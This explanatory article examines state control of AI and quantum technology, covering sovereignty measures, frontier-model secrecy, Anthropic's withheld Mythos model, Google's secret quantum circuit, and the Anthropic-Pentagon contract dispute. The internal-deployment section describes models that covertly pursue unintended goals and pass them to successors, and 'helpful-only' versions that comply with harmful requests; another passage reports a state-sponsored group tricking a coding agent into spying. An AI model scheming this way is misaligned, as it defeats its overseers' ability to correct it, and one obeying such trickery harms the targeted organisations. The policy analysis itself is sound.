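# Nationalisation of AI and quantum technology: state control for safety and sovereignty

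## What nationalisation means for AI and quantum technology

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company or its key assets from private to state ownership. Twentieth-century governments nationalised railways, coal mines, banks and oil fields. Artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of single atoms and particles to compute, measure and communicate, have mostly developed with less state control. Companies build many of the leading systems, while governments fund research, buy the products and regulate some of their uses.

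That arrangement came under strain in 2026. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The more widely used of the two came back on 1 July with tighter safeguards. The US government's order had kept a private product off the world market for nineteen days, although the government had bought no shares in the company and appointed no directors.

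### Owning a company and controlling its decisions

Control means deciding what a developer does, which is separate from holding its shares, taking its profits or having the right to sell. State direction is any measure by which a government decides what a technology developer builds, releases, sells or refuses, whoever owns it. The June order is an example of state direction without ownership.

A state can also own part of a company without controlling it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends that governments hold small stakes in AI companies through a separate public fund, with voting rights capped or suspended, so that citizens share the profits but ministers gain no say over the product. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes an older separation of formal authority from control, in the oil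 industry. Before the oil nationalisations, Middle Eastern governments signed concession agreements that gave American and British companies exclusive rights over oil-producing land. The companies controlled the land, although the governments remained formally sovereign over it.

Soft nationalisation is a gradual growth of state control over private developers through many separate policy measures, without a takeover. Some writers call this simply nationalisation. Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes as nationalisation, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. This broader usage has some basis, but it uses the same word for a research grant and an expropriation. The difference matters because a company that accepts a grant can still refuse a ministry's next request, while one that the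 ministry owns outright generally can't.

Technological sovereignty, as distinct from nationalisation, is a country's ability to obtain, run and govern a key technology without another state or a foreign company being able to cut it off. A government could nationalise its only AI laboratory and still have little sovereignty if all the laboratory's chips came from abroad, while a government that owned no laboratory could have a fair amount by running freely downloadable models on domestic computers.

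Writers use the word "sovereignty" loosely. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They propose measuring the share of the computing power a nation uses that is under its own control, and the same share for frontier models. A score of 1 means that everything is home-grown. They compare this to a country that buys foreign fighter aircraft, which may have a strong air force but depends on the seller until it can design and build its own. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) sets a lower bar for Britain, which is to keep enough capability and partnerships that outsiders cannot impose critical decisions. By that standard, a country can be sovereign with a score well below 1.

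Yew and colleagues separate four older meanings of sovereignty that governments mix together: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outside powers from domestic decisions, and recognition by other states. A "sovereign cloud" that an American firm sells to a European ministry may provide control over the border, because the data stay in the country, but fail to exclude outside powers. Woodward and Rogoyski ask which specific capabilities a state controls, at which layer of the technology, and at what cost, rather than treating sovereignty as a single condition. That question is more useful than the fractions, because a good national average doesn't help a hospital that loses its diagnostic software.

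### Frontier models and quantum machines

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Developers make one by passing huge amounts of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Further training turns the model into an assistant, or an agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Current examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Because the definition is relative, the models it covers change every few months.

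Quantum technology includes computers, sensors and communication systems. Quantum sensors measure time, gravity, acceleration or magnetic fields very precisely by using atoms' sensitivity to their surroundings. Armed forces want them mainly to navigate when an enemy jams satellite signals. Quantum communication sends encryption keys in single particles of light. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them, so the sender and receiver can detect the interception. Losses in optical fibre limit how far the keys can be sent.

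Quantum computers work with qubits, units that can hold a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. Because a measurement returns only one answer, a quantum algorithm arranges the combinations so that wrong answers tend to cancel and right ones reinforce each other. The machine does not simply try every possibility at once, as popular accounts often claim. Few problems are known to have a structure that allows a large gain in speed, but one of them underlies much of the world's encryption.

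Public-key encryption lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line. The widely used RSA method relies on a large number *N* that is the product of two primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from *N* is impossibly slow for ordinary computers at the sizes in use. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster way to do it on a quantum computer. The method can be illustrated with *N* = 15 and another number, say 7. Successive powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50, which share with 15 the factors 3 and 5, its two primes. When *N* is hundreds of digits long, finding the period is the hard step, and a quantum computer can do it quickly. A related method breaks the elliptic-curve systems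 that protect many websites and messages.

A code-breaking quantum computer is one large and reliable enough to break the public-key encryption now in common use. Existing qubits make too many errors, so engineers must combine many of them to get one reliable unit. No such computer exists yet, but intelligence services already care about it because they can record foreign traffic today and decrypt it later. A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for twenty years is at risk if the machine arrives in ten. The machine could also forge the digital signatures that computers use to check whether a software update is genuine. Defenders can switch to post-quantum cryptography, new mathematical schemes that run on ordinary computers and that no known quantum method breaks. The US standards agency published its first standards for these schemes in 2024. Replacing the old schemes everywhere takes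 years and does not protect messages already recorded.

For a government that wants control, the main difference between the two technologies is how easily the finished product spreads. Companies sell AI models to millions of customers, and a model's weights are a file that anyone who obtains it can easily copy. Several Chinese developers publish their weights: Moonshot AI scheduled those of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 for release in July 2026. An official can cut off a model that customers use through a company's servers, as the June order did, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

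Quantum computers are few and early in development. Many need specialist staff and either refrigerators that operate near absolute zero or complex laser systems. Shor's method has been public for three decades, but knowing it does not give anyone the machine needed to run it. A government can therefore hope to find, guard or buy the hardware. AI differs less from quantum computing in how it is made than in how it is used, because training a frontier model also takes rare equipment. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together hold about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

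### The argument for intervention

One argument connects these technologies to the growth of state control. It has five steps, the last of which is its conclusion:

1. Advanced AI and quantum systems change how much power a state has.
2. The aims of private developers can differ from the aims of the state.
3. Company secrecy hides that difference from officials.
4. Military dependence makes the difference costly.
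5. States therefore intervene to keep the systems consistent with their objectives.

Clancy and Naugle assume the first premise in their model and concede that it is open to debate. The best evidence for AI comes from computer security. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into spying on roughly thirty organisations, with the agent doing an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski note, however, that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The premise for quantum computers rests mainly on a machine that nobody is publicly known to have built.

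Governments respond to what they believe about a rival's companies as well as to what those companies can do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The analysts saw a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that sees a rival's companies this way has a reason to bring its own companies closer to the state, even if it is wrong.

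The second premise covers two different kinds of conflict. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, complain that both laboratories began with promises to serve humanity and that market incentives turned them into guardians of investor value. In this case, the government is supposed to restrain a company that is too commercial. In early 2026, however, Anthropic restrained the government by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Premise 2 is true in both cases. But even for a reader persuaded by the first, the argument's conclusion concerns the state's objectives, which are not always the public's.

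Secrecy and military dependence make officials feel they must act on a difference of aims. Officials cannot plan for a new capability if they learn of it only after a company has built it. If an army already relies on the product, a supplier's refusal can interrupt its operations. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Fried) observes that a military may regard a supplier with a right to suspend service as an operational vulnerability, however good the supplier's ethical reasons. These two premises fit AI much better than quantum computing, which armed forces do not yet depend on in daily operations. State interest in quantum companies has to rest largely on the difference of aims (premise 1) and on the fear that a rival will get there first.

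The conclusion can be read as a prediction or as a recommendation, and people who accept it as one often do not accept it as the other. In *Locked Down*, Leicht bases a prediction on political incentives. Companies can offer only probable assurances, such as that few users will get round a model's safeguards. Leicht expects intelligence officials to find such assurances insufficient and to want companies to ask permission beforehand.

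Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes furthest, treating state control as inevitable for any dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that alters the balance of power between states. Grogan's precedents include nuclear energy, the internet and cryptography. Cryptography is an awkward precedent because the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider the attempt a failure. The knowledge spread through publications and free software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Grogan limits the claim to "national security applications", which makes it easier to defend. But armed forces govern their own use of almost everything, so such control is little evidence of who will govern the rest of the market.

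Schneier and Sanders recommend that the US government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. Kalash also recommends a public share in AI companies, but warns that bad nationalisation would politicise the models and protect favoured firms. Supporting the recommendation to nationalise requires evidence that state control makes the technology safer or the country more independent. Examples of governments intervening cannot show this, although what governments do will confirm or refute the prediction of nationalisation.

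### From reporting rules to seizure

States that intervene have many options short of a takeover. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, gives the fullest account of the order in which the United States might use them. In the first stage, visibility, developers report on their models, submit them for testing, and disclose security incidents and large computing clusters. In the second, conditional permission, officials gain a say over particular releases, who may use the riskiest capabilities, and whether a company may publish its models' weights. In the third, operational integration, the laboratory runs classified projects, comes to depend on defence contracts, and gives the government priority in the use of its capacity. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

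Four triggers could push Washington to the third stage or beyond. A model might cross a recognised threshold of danger, for example by finding unknown software flaws or making biological engineering easier. Officials might learn of a major training run too late, or be unable to evaluate it independently. The armed forces might come to rely on frontier models for cyber operations or targeting, then demand guaranteed access and the power to override the supplier. A foreign shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, might also change political attitudes. The second and third triggers correspond closely to premises 3 and 4. According to the essay, China would probably steer private firms before seizing them, since the party-state already has many ways to direct them.

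Events have not always followed these stages in order. Anthropic's models entered classified US networks in July 2025, which is operational integration, eleven months before Executive Order 14409 gave officials a general way to examine new models before release. Governments also sometimes loosen control, as the Trump administration did in May 2025 when it rescinded its predecessor's export rule on advanced chips and model weights before the main obligations took effect. The scheme therefore works better as a ranking of measures by how deeply they intervene in a company than as a timetable.

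Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, had described a looser version in 2024, which they called soft nationalisation. They expected the US government to choose and combine policy measures as national-security concerns demanded, in no fixed order. These measures range from reporting duties and resident government inspectors, through customer vetting and approval of large training runs, to board seats and an outright ban on some research. They expected total nationalisation only as a last resort, because the companies are enormous and their AI work is closely integrated with the rest of their business, because a takeover would remove the competition that American officials credit for the country's lead, and because combinations of lesser measures would probably achieve the government's aims. Cheng and Katzke presented this as a description of likely behaviour and said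 they were not advocating it.

For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy about a future AI system that speeds up the work of leading AI research teams tenfold. Assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by 2035, the group gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. This comprised 14% for a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9% for a single private contractor, 4% for a government laboratory, 4% for the nationalisation of a company midway through the work, and 3% for legal compulsion.

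A takeover thus accounts for about an eighth of the government-led cases, which agrees with Cheng and Katzke. However, the estimates are uncertain. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, and three hours of structured discussion barely changed anyone's estimate. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* also uses a strict definition of a government-led project, in which officials must both decide when training starts and stops and acquire the finished model. The 34% therefore excludes a company that trains its own model under heavy regulation and needs official approval to release it, so the remaining 66% includes a good deal of soft nationalisation.

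## Company secrecy as a motive for control

Officials can buy and test a product that is on sale, but they rely mostly on the developer for information about an unreleased one. The main things AI developers keep private are the models that only their own staff use, their training data and methods, the details of their safety tests, and security incidents. Without training details, a government can only guess how soon a rival will build something similar, and without test results and incident records, it cannot tell whether a developer's safeguards work.

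### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual scorecard by university researchers, mostly in the United States. It scores companies on indicators, which are pieces of information they could publish, such as how much computing power they used in training. The indicators cover what goes into a model, its properties and release, and its effects once people use it. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including Chinese companies for the first time. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

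IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The drop from 2024 overstates the decline in transparency, because the 2025 edition used revised indicators and a different set of companies. Some disclosure did decline, though. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

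Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Companies said least about training data, training compute, and how people use the finished models. Most published test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memory.

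Publishing a model's weights does not solve the problem of secrecy. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of downloadable models, averaged only 30. A government can test a model it has downloaded, but the weights do not come with a list of its training data.

The index measures what the public can see. A company with a poor score may still brief officials in private, so the index is only indirect evidence that governments lack information. It is better evidence that market pressure alone does not produce openness, since companies in the same industry scored from 14 to 95.

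Companies have three main reasons for secrecy. Training methods are trade secrets, and a competitor who learns them can skip expensive experiments. Details of a model's design and storage could help a foreign intelligence service steal it. Some knowledge is also dangerous to publish, because a full account of how a model breaks into computers would teach attackers to do the same. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses and has less to lose from disclosure than rivals racing to build the most capable model.

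### Models that only the developer uses

Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will deploy their most capable systems internally first and may never release some of them. One reason is that researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company for building the next model than as a product. The other reason is competition. If the first company to reach some level of ability expects to take most of the market, it has little reason to let rivals use its best system or even know that it exists.

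The paper, published in April 2025, acknowledges that public evidence for this trend was thin at the time. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and had kept Voice Engine, a speech system, in-house for more than a year, partly to study its risks. These delays show a gap between what companies have and what outsiders know about, but not that the gap was growing.

The argument that internal deployment escapes oversight is stronger, because it rests on how companies organise their safety work. Companies do much of that work around a model's release, when outside testers try to break it, engineers add filters, and the company publishes a report. A model in internal use may have gone through none of this. Staff commonly experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with harmful requests that the public version would refuse. An internal model may also have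 wider permissions, which could let it read the company's confidential code, write part of the code that trains its successor, and run experiments on computing clusters. Since no customer sees the failures, the company also has less commercial reason to prevent them.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. A model might covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend, which researchers call scheming, and use its place in the research process to pass those goals on to later models. Or the model might work as intended and give one company an enormous economic and political advantage before anyone outside noticed. Both dangers would worry a government, but the second bears more directly on the state's own power. A ministry that regards a company as a rival centre of power will want to know about the company's internal models even if they are safe.

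The law may already cover more of companies' internal use of AI models than it seems to. Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could include internal use. Officials therefore often lack information more than legal authority, since they cannot apply a rule to a model they don't know about.

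The paper also proposes a remedy well short of a takeover. Companies would test for scheming before using a model internally, decide who may use it and for what, and describe it to selected government agencies. In return, the government might help with energy supply and security. The paper adds that many concerns about internal deployment would remain if companies merged with a government project or came under soft nationalisation. A state laboratory would have internal models too, and classification law might protect its secrets. Ministers would learn more under state ownership, but legislators, courts and the public might not.

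### The decision to withhold Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the preceding weeks the company had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

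Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called this a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

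Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the project in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet the company's security requirements. General release had to wait for safeguards against misuse that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had yet built. By October, the company was offering verified security professionals three tiers of access to its strongest models.

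The Cairo Review argues that a company that behaves this way has "conceded the central premise behind state control", which is that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. If that is true, somebody has to decide who gets the model, who monitors its use and when the restrictions end. OpenAI's internal rules, which tie stronger controls to dangerous levels of capability, also lead to such decisions. Once a company is making them, The Cairo Review argues, corporate governance differs little from state governance.

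The critic is right that choosing which countries' water companies may repair their software first is a matter of public safety. A country whose utilities were not on the list could do little about it, which is a loss of technological sovereignty even though no foreign government caused it. But Anthropic conceded less than the critic suggests. It accepted that somebody should control access, but that need not be a state. The company proposed that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually run the work.

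Developers also have a reason to announce less if announcing a dangerous capability strengthens the case for taking control of the company. Anthropic told officials about the model's offensive abilities and was in ongoing discussions with them. In June, the US government restricted access to two later Anthropic models, which gave developers a recent example of government intervention.

### A secret quantum circuit

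Anthropic could not safely describe flaws that nobody had yet fixed, so it published cryptographic hashes of the details, short digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had known. Google's quantum researchers had done the same a week earlier, as part of a more ambitious attempt to prove a result without revealing it.

The result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, on which Bitcoin depends. A public key in this system is a point on a curve, which the owner's software computes by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times. An ordinary computer cannot feasibly recover that number from the public key. Shor's method can recover it by adding points in quantum superposition. These additions account for most of the computation, so a more efficient way of adding two points reduces the computing resources needed for the whole attack.

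Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported a circuit (a sequence of operations on qubits) that would break a 256-bit key with at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. On standard assumptions about superconducting hardware, the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. A second version, with up to 1,450 error-corrected qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates, could recover a private key about nine minutes after the public key appeared, if the machine had done the first half of the calculation in advance.

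The authors published these costs so that defenders would know how little time they might have, and withheld the circuits so that attackers would not get instructions. That left readers with a claim and no evidence. To supply some, the authors used a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing why it is true. It worked as follows:

1. They wrote a public program that takes a point-addition circuit, counts its qubits and gates, and checks its answers on about nine thousand random inputs. An ordinary computer can do this because, on one input at a time, the circuit performs ordinary reversible arithmetic.
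2. They published a hash of the secret circuit. The hash does not reveal the circuit, but any change to the circuit would change the hash.
3. They generated the test inputs from the circuit's own data, so that they could not simply pick inputs on which it happened to succeed.
4. They ran the program inside software that produces a mathematical certificate along with the result. Anyone can use the certificate to check that the program ran properly on some hidden circuit and that the circuit passed.

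A circuit that gave a wrong answer on one input in a thousand would have about a one in 8,000 chance of passing all 9,024 tests (0.999^9,024). Shor's algorithm tolerates rare errors, so these tests are good enough. The certificate covers only the size and accuracy of the addition circuit. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits rests on separate assumptions about hardware that nobody has yet built at that scale.

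A proof of this kind also depends on the checking program. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company forged a certificate for a circuit that appeared to use no Toffoli gates. One bug let the circuit perform these gates without adding to the count, and another let it erase information, which a quantum circuit cannot do. Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims. But a regulator that accepted such certificates in place of inspection would have to examine the software very carefully.

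The secret lasted two months, until Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published full designs with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that by 26 July, more than a hundred participants in an open contest, working with AI agents, had found a circuit whose qubit count multiplied by its gate count was less than half of Google's figure. They present the comparison as context rather than a formal victory, because the two circuits solve slightly different versions of the task and the teams counted resources differently.

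Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the original method, was not surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that Google had already published the main trick, a way of multiplying numbers in less space, in an earlier paper. He adds that announcing a hidden solution attracted people to the problem and assured them it could be solved. Gidney had agreed to withhold the method after others objected to publishing it, but now concludes, "We should just publish openly."

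The U.S. government's role in this is unclear. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say that Google "engaged with the U.S. government" before publishing, which could mean anything from a courtesy call to a firm request. Although Washington can order secrecy for some inventions, a legal ban would have had limited reach because Schrottenloher works in Rennes, France.

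Withholding a capability can still be worthwhile if it lasts long enough for people to fix the flaws that the capability could exploit. Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos within six to twelve months. A software maker can fix an urgent flaw in days or weeks, although fixing thousands takes much longer. Replacing elliptic-curve encryption everywhere will take years, so two months of secrecy did almost nothing to help its users. The published estimate of what an attack would require helped them more, because it gave them a reason to start replacing the encryption.

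### What access is worth

A government that faces a secretive developer usually asks to see the product before it seeks ownership of the company, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that a new model has a 2% chance of containing a hidden danger that would cause society a loss of 500 units. Releasing it untested then causes an average loss of 10 units (2% of 500). Delaying the release causes a loss of 20 units but gives engineers time to remove any danger.

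A test costs 1 unit. It catches 80% of dangers and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe models, and the government delays a release only after an alarm. Missed dangers cost an average of 0.02 × 0.2 × 500 = 2 units. Real alarms occur in 1.6% of cases and false alarms in 4.9%, so delays of 20 units each cost an average of 0.065 × 20 = 1.3 units. Including the test, the average total is 4.3 units.

| Policy (invented figures) | Test | Undetected danger | Delays | Average cost |
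|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Delay every release | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Test that catches 80% of dangers | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Test that catches 30% of dangers | 1 | 7 | 1.1 | 9.1 |

Access comes before ownership because it brings most of the benefit for a small part of the trouble. Good access more than halves the expected loss. A perfect test, with no misses or false alarms, would reduce it to 1.4: 1 for the test and 0.4 for the necessary delays. So even if owning the company gave officials perfect information, it would save at most another 2.9 units, not counting the expense of buying the shares and replacing any engineers who left.

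The last row shows how secrecy can push a government further toward control. If a developer gives testers a restricted version of the model, or too little time, and the test catches only 30% of dangers, the saving nearly disappears. If the test catches less than about 21%, testing is worse than doing nothing. At 30%, perfect information would be worth another 7.7 units, so officials have a much better argument for putting their own people inside the company.

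The calculation depends heavily on two assumptions, that somebody acts on the alarm and that the danger is as likely as assumed. If the company releases the model despite the alarm, the expected loss is 11 units, the original 10 plus 1 for the useless test, so a government that has access will soon want some power to delay release as well. If the danger were ten times rarer, the expected loss would be 1 unit for releasing without a test and 2.2 for testing first. Nobody knows how likely the danger is, and much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of state testing is about that number.

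### Disclosure without direction

Someone who accepts this arithmetic can still argue that officials need information, and that a law can require companies to provide it without letting the state decide what they release. Three American states have taken roughly this approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employee whistleblowers. Developers must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

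New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article by the trade news site The Paypers. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added a check on what companies report about themselves. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

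Together, these laws deal with much of what companies keep private. Officials learn of incidents and see how a developer says it tests its models. In Illinois, an outsider will also tell them whether the developer does so. Training methods stay largely secret, which is probably right, because officials can judge most dangers from what a model does. The laws' weakness is that they rely on the company's own judgement. California receives a summary of the developer's assessment, which may be reassuring only because the assessment was careless. Audits should help, but the first ones are more than a year away.

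Companies still have reasons for secrecy when a law requires disclosure. Each office that holds sensitive files is another place from which a spy can steal them. SB 53 therefore allows developers to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. Such exceptions are necessary but easy to abuse, since outsiders cannot see what developers have removed. State testing carries a greater risk of theft if it requires access to the model itself. It can also shift secrecy from companies to the government. The federal review of new models uses a classified test, so the public cannot judge that either.

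Disclosure can be an alternative to state control or the start of it, depending on what happens after a bad report. The Cairo Review counts reporting duties as the first stage of a path that can end in seizure. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because governments collect safety reports from many industries they have no wish to own. But these three laws mainly require companies to publish, report and submit to audit, so an official who wants to stop a release after reading an alarming report will need the company's agreement or some further power.

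Disclosure also can't settle a disagreement that both sides already understand. Anthropic had told the Pentagon which uses of Claude it would refuse, and the two still disagreed.

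## Military dependence as a motive for control

In early 2026 the Pentagon objected to two clauses in its contract with Anthropic, but it could not quickly switch suppliers because its staff and contractors already relied on Anthropic's model, Claude. The disagreement grew into a dispute over who controls military AI, and by the autumn two federal courts had reached opposite results.

### From arms factories to AI companies

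The defence-industrial complex is the network of armed forces, agencies, contractors and investors whose budgets and plans depend on one another. President Dwight Eisenhower popularised the idea as the "military-industrial complex" in his farewell address of January 1961. Before the Second World War, the United States had no permanent arms industry, and factories that made ploughs or cars switched to weapons in wartime. Eisenhower accepted that the Cold War required a permanent arms industry, but warned against the complex gaining "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought".

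Such influence can arise without a conspiracy. An air force wants a bomber, a company wants to build it, and a member of Congress wants the factory's jobs, so all three support the same budget. Eisenhower also gave a less famous warning that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite", meaning that the experts who supply the state would end up deciding what it needs.

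The early electronics industry depended heavily on the government. In 1962 the US government bought almost every integrated circuit that American companies made, mainly for missiles and the space programme. By 1968 its share had fallen to a little over a third, because computer makers had become large customers too. Civilian money then funded most of the development of cloud computing and AI.

The armed forces buy AI from companies that could survive without their business. Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, earns roughly three-quarters of its revenue from the US government and can hardly refuse its main customer, but Google could. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used the company's software to identify objects in drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The loss embarrassed the Pentagon, but it came early enough for the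 military to continue the project with other suppliers.

### How a supplier becomes hard to replace

A military comes to depend on an AI supplier through contracts, security clearances and integration into working systems, which make the supplier expensive to lose. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records how this happened with Claude. American intelligence and defence agencies began using the model in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. Officials vetted Anthropic for eighteen months before clearing its facilities for Top Secret work. In June 2025 the company received the highest cloud-security approvals for unclassified government data, and in July it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI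 and xAI received agreements of the same size that summer.

Contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government and used it to write others. A replacement model has to pass its own security tests, and engineers must then adapt each product and check that it still works. When the government decided to drop Claude, it gave itself six months.

Dependence on one supplier creates what economists call a "hold-up" problem. Once a customer has invested in a supplier's product, the supplier can demand better terms because leaving would waste the investment. The customer can protect itself by keeping several suppliers, by obtaining a copy of the product that the supplier can't withdraw, or, if it is a government, by using its power as one. The Pentagon had partly taken the first two precautions. It had three other AI developers under contract, and Anthropic could not switch off the copies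 of Claude it had delivered. In February 2026 the Pentagon turned to its power as part of the government.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

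In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts from December until early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

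On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers defence systems and can be excluded from military contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel production, to obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use. The two threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

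Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

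Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, whose memorandum had called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei about the contract draft: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

Two courts were needed because the Pentagon had used two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. It defines supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage such a system, plant a harmful function in it or otherwise undermine it. Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*),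 dates from 2018 and covers suppliers of information technology to any federal agency. It normally requires notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, but makes an exception for urgent national-security interests. It also refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", whereas the older law refers to "an adversary".

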